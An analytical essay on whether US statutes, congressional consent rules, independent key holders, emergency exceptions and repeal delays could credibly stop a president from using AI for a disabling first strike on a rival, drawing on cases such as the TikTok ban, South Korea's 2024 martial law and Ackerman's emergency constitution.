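Sometimes a president leaves a law unenforced. In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, until 19 January 2025 to sell its American business. If it did not, app stores and hosting companies would face heavy fines for carrying TikTok. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline. On 20 January Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. He extended the delay several times, although the law allowed only one extension, under conditions he had not met. The attorney general assured Apple, Google and other companies in writing that they had incurred no liability, arguing that a shutdown would interfere with the president's constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs. No court ordered the government to enforce the law before a sale closed in January 2026.

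Large majorities in both houses passed a national security law aimed at a Chinese company, and the president then suspended it for a year. The suspension helped China, but Chinese officials could reasonably expect a law protecting China to be just as easy to suspend.

In May 2014, Obama broke a law when he exchanged five Taliban prisoners at Guantánamo Bay for Bowe Bergdahl, a captured American soldier. A statute required 30 days' notice to Congress before the Pentagon spent money on such a transfer, but the administration gave none, arguing that delay would have endangered Bergdahl. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, concluded that the Pentagon had violated both the notice rule and the Antideficiency Act, but nobody faced charges. The Iran-Contra affair had lasted longer only because it stayed secret. The Bergdahl exchange became public within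 hours, but by then it could not be reversed.

### South Korea's six hours

South Korea's parliament has come closest to stopping emergency rule at the speed AI might require. At about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. A military decree banned political activity, including in parliament, and soldiers and police moved to surround the parliament building. Members climbed the fences to get in while their staff barricaded the doors.

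Under South Korea's constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all members of parliament demand it. At about 1 a.m., the 190 of 300 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end it. Yoon lifted martial law around 4.30 a.m. Parliament impeached him on 14 December 2024, the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, and he stood trial for insurrection.

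The rule helped because Yoon had no veto. In the United States, by contrast, the majorities that voted against the border emergency failed to end it. But South Korea's members could vote only because the soldiers hesitated. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the members out and that he had not done so. Davidson and colleagues argue that replacing soldiers with AI systems might remove this reluctance. Parliament also took about two and a half hours after the declaration to vote, and an AI attack launched alongside the declaration might be over by then.

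### How other constitutions deal with emergencies

South Korea is typical in having explicit rules for emergencies. Bjørnskov and Voigt report in *State of Emergency* that nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, and that half of the governments with such provisions used them during the Covid pandemic. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014. The American constitution contains very little on emergencies beyond allowing the suspension of habeas corpus during rebellion or invasion, so Congress has had to supply the rules by statute.

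Emergency provisions differ in who may declare an emergency, on what grounds, and what powers follow. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) combine six such features into an index of how much emergency power a constitution offers, and sort constitutions into six groups. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* argues that constitutions focus far more on how emergencies begin than on how they must end.

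The closest evidence on whether governments use more generous emergency provisions more often is about unlawful declarations. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 declarations in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* and classified 115, or 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocracies broke their own rules more often than democracies did, and political turmoil led to more violations than natural disasters did. Among 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events, unlawful ones were more likely where the constitution listed more grounds for an emergency, so broad permission evidently did not keep governments within the law.

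Unlawful emergencies were also more likely in countries with two legislative chambers than in those with one, possibly because governments that expect a second chamber to block them are more tempted to bypass the legislature. This is a problem for attempts to make a promise credible by adding veto players. The sample is small and the finding is a correlation, but it fits the worry that a very demanding approval rule for AI would encourage presidents to go around it.

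### Whether law or politics restrains a president

Most of these American cases fit an argument that the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make in *The Executive Unbound*. As Huq (2012) summarizes it in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, Congress and the courts can do little to restrain the executive, especially in a crisis, because they have less information than the president and react more slowly. Presidents hold back because they want to be re-elected, stay popular or be remembered well. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, Posner and Vermeule find the same pattern after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and in the financial crisis of 2008. Both times, Congress gave the executive large new powers, and politics shaped the outcome more than legal limits did.

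Huq answers with an example from that financial crisis. On 25 September 2008 the treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, went down on one knee in the White House and begged Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, for legislation. He and the chairman of the Federal Reserve had just told congressional leaders that the Reserve had reached the limits of its legal authority. The executive understood the problem far better than Congress did and expected a depression, so on Posner and Vermeule's theory it should have acted on its own. In 2011 Obama likewise declined to borrow beyond the legal debt limit on his own authority, although Posner and Vermeule publicly urged him to. Congress also blocked his plan to empty the prison at Guantánamo by denying money for transfers. Huq accepts that law often fails, but argues that law and politics make each other more effective.

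These cases are convincing, but in all of them the president needed something that only others could provide. The bank rescue required hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors might have refused bonds of doubtful legality. Closing Guantánamo would have taken months and been visible to everyone. Obama respected the ban that stood in the way of closing it, yet he broke the notice rule for a prisoner exchange that was over in a day, and an AI attack would be much more like the exchange.

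If Posner and Vermeule are right, a rival should pay more attention to American voters than to American statutes, but the experiments on broken promises give it little reason to trust the voters either. A review published by Lawfare also raises a difficulty with their theory, asking whether political restraint would work as well if people stopped believing that law should bind the president. Public anger over a broken law depends on people thinking that the law deserved obedience.

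*The Constraining, Liberating, and Informational Effects of Nonbinding Law* (Fox and Stephenson, 2015) uses a formal model to show that a law can affect what leaders do even if no court enforces it. Voters don't know whether a leader is biased towards some action, so a leader who accepts a burden to obey the law gives them evidence of good faith. But the same law can also lead someone to act who would otherwise have done nothing, because complying with it reassures voters about the action. An emergency exception in an AI law could therefore make an attack easier, since a hesitant president might go ahead after meeting its terms, whereas having no legal cover at all would have deterred them.

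Posner and Vermeule's own advice to presidents has a similar drawback for rivals. *The Credible Executive* (2007) suggests that well-meaning presidents can earn trust by giving up some control. Franklin Roosevelt put two Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, in charge of the War and Navy departments, where they would learn enough to expose him if his strategy departed too far from the public interest. Harry Truman worked with Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator and former isolationist, to persuade Americans that the Soviet threat was real. People in such positions could tell the public if a president's claim of an AI emergency was invented. But if they endorsed the claim, the president would have more freedom to act, and a frightened rival would be worse off.

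### Majorities that have to keep growing

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed a way to let governments act in an emergency without making their emergency powers permanent. In *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), the executive may act alone for up to one week if the legislature is sitting and up to two if it is not. The emergency then lapses unless a majority of legislators votes to continue it for two or three months. Another two months requires 60 percent of the vote, the next two months require 70 percent, and every extension after that requires 80 percent.

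As the required majority grows, a smaller minority can end the emergency. Ackerman expects this to make the executive more careful from the start, because it will soon need its opponents' votes. Legislators who supported the emergency while the public was frightened can later oppose it without looking weak. The executive would also be tempted to hide its mistakes, so Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority of seats on the oversight committees, which would see every document immediately. Under his rule, the 2019 border emergency would have needed a majority to continue past its first weeks, and only 41 senators supported it.

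Ackerman prefers these votes to careful definitions of an emergency, because a president can always find lawyers to stretch a definition. He thinks Congress could enact much of the scheme as an ordinary statute. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) attacks his approach and opposes setting the Constitution aside in times of danger, even to protect it.

South Africa has a simpler version. Under section 37 of its constitution, in the text published by Acts Online, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension, of up to three months, needs a simple majority, and every later one needs 60 percent. Ackerman welcomed the idea but saw a weakness, because the African National Congress then held 266 of the 400 seats, enough to renew an emergency indefinitely without any other party. It has held only 159 since the 2024 election,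 so it would now need votes from other parties.

When Covid arrived, however, the government used a different law. On 15 March 2020 a minister declared a "state of disaster", which ends after three months unless the minister extends it, a month at a time, by publishing a notice. The country went into lockdown, and the state of disaster lasted just over two years without any of the votes that section 37 requires. The opposition Democratic Alliance argued that this was a state of emergency under another name.

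In February 2026 the Constitutional Court of South Africa rejected that argument by six to three in *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs and Others* (2026). The majority reasoned that a state of emergency allows the government to depart from the Bill of Rights, while under a state of disaster every restriction can still be challenged in the ordinary way, and courts had struck down several. The distinction is reasonable, but the case still shows how a government can avoid a strict emergency rule when a less demanding statute gives it the powers it needs. Trump did much the same when he switched from one tariff law to another.

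Another problem with applying Ackerman's rule to AI is that it is most permissive at the start. He designed it for terrorism, where fear is greatest at first and then fades. With AI, the first week could be the most dangerous, and a president who could act alone for that week might need no extension. Requiring a high majority from the start would protect a rival better. Germany already requires a two-thirds vote in the Bundestag to declare a "state of defence" when an armed attack is under way or imminent. Ackerman also denies that terrorism threatens the existence of Western states. He concedes that a blank cheque may be plausible against a threat that does, and a president facing a rival's superintelligence would claim to face such a threat.

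The Roman Republic had a limit better suited to this problem. In a crisis, its two chief magistrates, the consuls, could appoint a dictator for up to six months, but neither could appoint himself. The dictator had vast powers to suppress disorder and defend the state but, as Ackerman notes, no authority to begin an offensive war.

### AI as the emergency

In August 2023 President Biden declared a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) over advances in sensitive technologies, including AI, by "countries of concern", and named China as one. He used the declaration only to restrict American investment in Chinese companies, but the same reasoning could support stronger measures as the stakes rise. The Cato Institute's *IEEPA tariffs and Supreme Court* describes a hypothetical president who bans imports of petrol cars after linking fossil fuels to foreign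 adversaries. Emergency measures over AI would need a much less strained argument.

The president could also treat the United States' own lead as the emergency. Officials might warn that the country had a few months to secure a permanent advantage, and that a rival would close the gap if Washington respected its limits. This kind of threat would have no obvious end, since there would always be another rival or model to fear. The officials' warning could also serve as the kind of "new information" that erased most of the public penalty in Levy and colleagues' experiment.

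A rival's reaction could give the president an even stronger reason to invoke emergency powers. If China, fearing domination, sabotaged an American data centre, the president could claim to be repelling an attack. Courts and Congress are less likely to resist that reason for setting legal limits aside than any other. The sabotage would then have freed the United States from the limit that was meant to make such sabotage unnecessary.

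A rival that knows sabotage would free the president from legal limits has one more reason to avoid sabotage, so emergency powers are not entirely bad for peace. But the trigger might have nothing to do with the rival, as with India's nuclear tests in 1998. For instance, American intelligence might wrongly blame China for an accident.

Emergency exceptions can matter more than the strength of the ordinary limit. The rival in the earlier example sees a 30 percent chance that a future president will want to exploit a decisive advantage. If the ordinary limit would stop nine such presidents out of ten, but an emergency claim would get around it half the time, the risk to the rival is 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 17 percent. Strengthening the ordinary limit until it stopped 99 out of 100 would lower the risk only to about 15 percent, while halving the chance that an emergency claim succeeds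 would lower it to about 10 percent.

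## What a combined law would contain and what it would cost

A president can get around a ban by declaring an emergency, or get around a consent rule by keeping an attack secret. A law that combined several safeguards could prevent some of these evasions, but no bill before Congress does this. This table outlines a hypothetical US statute with illustrative numbers.

| Clause | What it would require | Main effect on a president who wants to attack |
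|---|---|---|
| 1. Forbidden act | No official or contractor may carry out or threaten a "disabling attack" on another state, or spend public money on one | Penalty |
| 2. Prior consent | Both houses must first pass a resolution that names the target and expires after 30 days | Barrier, if the operators insist on seeing it |
| 3. Key holders | Systems able to make such an attack stay locked until four of five holders agree, and the president can dismiss only two of them | Barrier |
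| 4. Disclosure | The government must publish every waiver, suspension and legal opinion on the law within five days | Penalty, and some warning for the rival |
| 5. Emergencies | The president may defend the country at once, but may reply with a disabling attack only after three named people confirm a nuclear or disabling attack on the United States or an ally | Keeps the barrier in place |
| 6. Repeal | A repeal or weakening of the law takes effect after twelve months | Warning only |
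| 7. Matching limit | Congress may suspend the ban for six months if the named rival breaks the same limit | Loosens the limit, but gives the rival a reason for restraint |

### The ban, the consent rule and the keys

Patell and Guest use "first strike" for a pre-emptive attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation, whether or not it involves nuclear weapons. Clause 1 turns this into a test of effects by forbidding any attack that is likely to disable another state's nuclear forces, early-warning systems, command networks or leadership, if AI helped to plan the attack, carry it out or design the weapon. The president could not avoid the ban by arguing that no American soldier was in danger, as Harold Koh did over Libya. The clause covers everyone who acts for the government, so White House staff could not claim to be exempt, as they did over Nicaragua.

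The combined law would not cover slower harms, such as a leading state using AI to ruin a rival's economy or manipulate its politics. Legislators could widen the definition to include them, but then much ordinary economic pressure might count as a breach, and it would be hard to tell when the government had broken its word.

The closest model for clause 2 is Senator Edward Markey's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*. It would deny money for a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war in a declaration that "expressly authorizes such strike". A similar rule for AI would stop presidents from relying on old or vague authorizations, as they did with those of 2001 and 2002. But Congress might grant express authorization, and it could do so by an ordinary law without repealing anything, so the twelve-month delay in clause 6 would never begin.

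Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require written approval from an under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for "high-consequence" uses of AI, which include nuclear weapons, lethal targeting, domestic surveillance and cyber operations. These officials all work for the president, so the rule might stop a careless programme but probably not a deliberate presidential decision. Clause 3 would instead require agreement from at least two people whom the president could not dismiss. They could refuse even a secret attack that would be over in an hour. But this requirement would not prevent the use of a weapon that an AI system had already designed, or of a model copy that the government had hidden. The president would also argue that it unlawfully limits a commander in chief.

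### Disclosure and emergencies

Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* would make the Pentagon notify Congress within five days of waiving its ban on certain autonomous weapons. The notice would have to be unclassified, but the secretary could add a classified annex. Clause 4 extends this idea to legal opinions, so government lawyers could not secretly decide the law did not apply, as they did with the ban on torture. But the annex could contain everything that mattered, and no publication can prove that an undeclared system doesn't exist.

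Visits to data centres might reassure rivals a little. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration was pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. If they can agree to that, they might later open their data centres too, although visitors would learn more about the chips than about the software.

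Markey's bill handles emergencies better than a presidential declaration would, because it requires people other than the president to confirm the emergency. It treats a nuclear attack as a first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that someone has already struck the United States or certain allies with nuclear weapons. Since the president can dismiss both officials, clause 5 adds a key holder whom the president cannot dismiss.

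Under clause 5, sabotage of an American data centre would not justify a disabling attack, though the government could respond in other ways. The clause could still fail if all three people believed the same mistaken intelligence, or if the president claimed a constitutional power to ignore them.

### When the rival breaks a matching limit

A reciprocal clause has to specify whose breach counts and who decides whether it happened. Any country's test could end the 1992 ban on nuclear testing, and India's ended it permanently. Under Clause 7, only a breach by one named rival counts, and it suspends the law's ban for a fixed time and only for the kind of attack that rival made.

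The clause should depend on what the rival does, not on whether it has passed a similar law. A Chinese statute would not bind the Communist Party, so Washington would gain little by demanding one.

Compliance would be harder to prove, because an AI intrusion into a command network would leave much less to measure than an anti-satellite test or a nuclear explosion. The 1985 ban on anti-satellite tests worked partly because both sides could see a breach on radar. Even underground nuclear explosions, which shake the ground, can be difficult to detect. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, described an experiment meant to help the United States detect a kind of nuclear test that China allegedly conducts in secret.

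Patell and Guest point to an arrangement that avoids long arguments over proof. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any participant could report serious non-performance to the UN Security Council, and sanctions returned unless the Council voted to keep them off. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later despite Russian and Chinese objections. A snapback favors the accuser, which in an AI law would be the leading state itself. That state could escape its promise by making an allegation, so Clause 7 requires Congress to vote for the suspension. This protects the rival less than an independent finding would, since a hawkish Congress might accept weak evidence.

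### What a year's notice is worth

Clause 6 could reduce the rival's reason to attack now, even though it cannot prevent repeal. Suppose the rival that would lose 20 by attacking and 100 by being dominated is sure that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. It sees a 30 percent chance that the law will fail and that a president will exploit the advantage. Its expected loss from waiting is 30, which is more than 20, so it attacks.

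Now suppose that two-thirds of this risk would come through repeal, with a year's notice. The leader would be stronger by then, so attacking would cost the rival 30 instead of 20. The expected loss from waiting becomes

0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 100 = 16,

and the rival waits. Repeal is just as likely as before, but the rival no longer has to decide today. If the notice came too late for an attack to stop the leader, the expected loss would be 30 again.

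In this example, there is still a 20 percent chance of war after the notice. The delay is more useful if the rival can spend the year on something less drastic, such as dispersing its missiles. Patell and Guest see a similar use for a limited period of safety, during which the two sides could negotiate or the rival could restore some balance through its own AI research. If such measures protected the rival at a loss of 15, the expected loss from waiting would drop to 13. Legislators who expected repeal to cause alarm would also have a reason to vote against it.

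Nuclear testing has a longer delay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the United States would need 24 to 36 months to resume explosive tests. But a National Academies study that it cites found that environmental, health and safety rules cause more of this delay than the technical work does, and the president can waive those rules in a national emergency. An AI system could be ready in minutes, so a legal delay would be physically enforced only if the keys could not be bypassed or the government had dismantled the necessary equipment.

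### Can one Congress slow down the next?

Congress recently tried and failed to impose a waiting period on a president. In 2019 it required the executive to notify congressional committees 120 days before announcing that the United States was leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. On 22 May 2020 the Trump administration told Congress that it would announce the withdrawal immediately. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) argues that Congress cannot delay the use of a power that the Constitution gives to the president alone.

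The United States left the Open Skies Treaty on 22 November. Other governments got the six months' notice the treaty promised them, but Congress never got the 120 days' notice it was due. The European Leadership Network's *Open Skies* (2020) observed that many people believed the withdrawal broke American law, and that most members of Congress did not want it. This is only one case, and the president gave up little by keeping to the treaty's notice period. Still, a government that wanted a rival to count on a year's notice would probably do well to promise it to the rival directly as well as in a statute.

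The Open Skies opinion does not apply directly to clause 6, because a president cannot repeal a statute alone. Congress can repeal both the statute and the delay. Under American constitutional law, "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors". Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, write that the Supreme Court treats this principle as an axiom, although they think the principle is mistaken. The blog Notice & Comment discusses Judge Bumatay's argument that Congress cannot add to the Constitution's steps for making a law, which are passage by both houses and presentation to the president.

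Legislators cannot easily solve this by requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) explains that such a requirement works only if ordinary legislation cannot repeal the requirement itself. Otherwise, a later majority could add one sentence to its bill to make the repeal immediate. A rival should count on the year's notice only if it expects that majority to respect the notice period.

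Even if the courts allowed the delay, it would still face a democratic objection. Voters might elect a House because it promised to repeal the law, and a year's delay would use up half of its two-year term. The people who passed the law might have misjudged the danger, and their successors would have to live with the mistake. Supporters can reply that clause 6 only delays the later majority's decision, and that clause 2 moves a decision from one person to an elected legislature.

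The objection is more serious when a limit is physical. Levinson and Sachs point out that politicians can entrench a policy without a formal rule against repeal. A government could, for example, give an ally the only copy of a key. Because American voters could not get the key back by winning an election, this would reassure a rival more than clause 6 would, but it would also trouble supporters of democracy.

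### What the leader would give up

Under clause 5, the president could not respond to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by disabling China's nuclear command network unless Congress consented, and Beijing might gamble that Congress would refuse. Allies would also notice that Congress might refuse. In 2016 Barack Obama considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, but dropped the idea after Japan and other allies reportedly objected. Markey's bill would allow a nuclear response to a conventional invasion of Japan only if Congress declared war and expressly authorized the response.

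Mazarr offers a partial reply, arguing that peace between the nuclear powers in the Cold War depended on guaranteed retaliation, not on threats to strike first. The invented law would leave retaliation intact, and the government could protect it further by hiding and dispersing its AI systems. This argument is convincing for attacks on the United States but less so for attacks on its allies, because NATO long relied on threatening to use nuclear weapons first against a larger Soviet army. Under the law, the president could still use AI without consent to sink an invasion fleet. Allies would therefore lose only the most extreme form of help, but some may value that form most.

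The law could also slow down defence. Patell and Guest warn that an enemy might trick a weapon that unlocks only under attack into concluding that no attack is happening. An enemy could also stop human key holders from unlocking weapons by cutting their communications or killing them. Substitute holders in several cities would reduce this risk, and systems that only repair networks or intercept missiles would need no keys. Cyberattacks would remain a difficult case. To stop one, defenders may have to break into the computers it comes from, and they may not know for hours whether those computers also serve a nuclear command network.

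A frightened rival might relax once the law passed, but an ambitious one might use its new safety to threaten its neighbours, much as Hanoi took advantage of the 1973 funding ban. The leader cannot be sure which kind of rival it faces, and China could be both frightened and ambitious. The law is a better choice if the main danger is the rival's fear, but it would be a poor one if the rival did not intend to attack the leader and was only waiting for a chance to attack another country.

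The rival might also ask for more. Patell and Guest raise this as an open problem, because once a state can make believable promises, its adversaries have a reason to extort them. After a ban on disabling attacks, Beijing could demand advanced chips or an end to arms sales to Taiwan. They suggest concentrating on commitment devices that suit reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty, and cannot easily serve other demands. The difficulty of passing legislation would help, because an American negotiator could truthfully say that Congress had barely passed this law and would not pass another.

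Finally, a sudden law against AI first strikes could suggest that the United States was close to being able to launch one. Patell and Guest think the benefits of such signals probably outweigh this risk, because a new restriction is weak evidence of a decisive advantage and could equally be a response to a lesser weapon. Congress could reduce the risk by acting years before the capability exists. But clause 4 would keep creating the same problem, since a rival could learn what the Pentagon was working on from each published waiver or legal opinion.

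### Would a leader pass such a law?

A leader would have selfish reasons to accept such limits. A preventive war could destroy its data centres and much else, and a government that expects an aggressive successor might want to bind that successor. Limits can also preserve a lead. The United States has conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and has better computers for simulating them, so a general halt to testing suits it. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that specialists expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full tests, which would help them catch up. This argument applies poorly to AI because a ban on disabling attacks would leave rivals free to train better models, whereas a test ban stops them from learning.

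The political record is discouraging. The Council for Livable World's *Senator Markey and Rep. Lieu Introduce the Restricting First Use of Nuclear* (2017) notes that the first version of Markey's bill dates from 2016, when Obama was president, and applied to presidents of either party. The bill still had only seven Senate sponsors when Markey reintroduced it in January 2025. A combined law would be harder to pass. Patell and Guest suspect that bundling war powers with arms exports and national emergencies hurt the National Security Powers Act, and the invented statute bundles even more. Its supporters might do better to pass the clauses one at a time, although a rival would then see gaps in the law for years.

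Congress has limited a president partly for the sake of foreign countries, but those countries were allies. A 2023 law forbids the president to leave NATO without Senate approval or an act of Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), it appears to be the first statute to prohibit a president from withdrawing from a treaty unilaterally. The law conflicts with the Open Skies opinion. A court might now be willing to rule on such a dispute, but it might find that nobody had the right to sue. Unlike NATO, a law whose declared purpose was to protect China would have very few supporters in Congress.

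Laws that protect Americans are more likely to pass, and they might reassure foreigners as a by-product. So far, their bans do little to reassure a rival. Slotkin's bill opens with the statement that the armed forces must adopt AI aggressively to maintain "global military preeminence". González, a critic quoted in Responsible Statecraft, says it is misleading to suggest that the proposed legislation would prohibit military use of AI.

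The procedures in these bills are more promising than their bans. Gillibrand's list of high-consequence uses already includes both cyber operations and domestic surveillance. Congress could require one of the approvers to come from outside the executive, which would be a smaller step than writing a new law about China. Liang reports that the Senate committee's defence bill would require autonomous weapons to record how they select targets. Investigators could use these records to establish a breach abroad as well as at home.

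For this to work, the law would have to require outside approval to run the model at all, whatever the target. A model that can break into a Chinese command network can probably also break into the computers of an American newspaper or opposition party. Americans who feared that would have their own reasons to defend the requirement. It would protect China too, until Congress or the president's lawyers created an exception for foreign targets.
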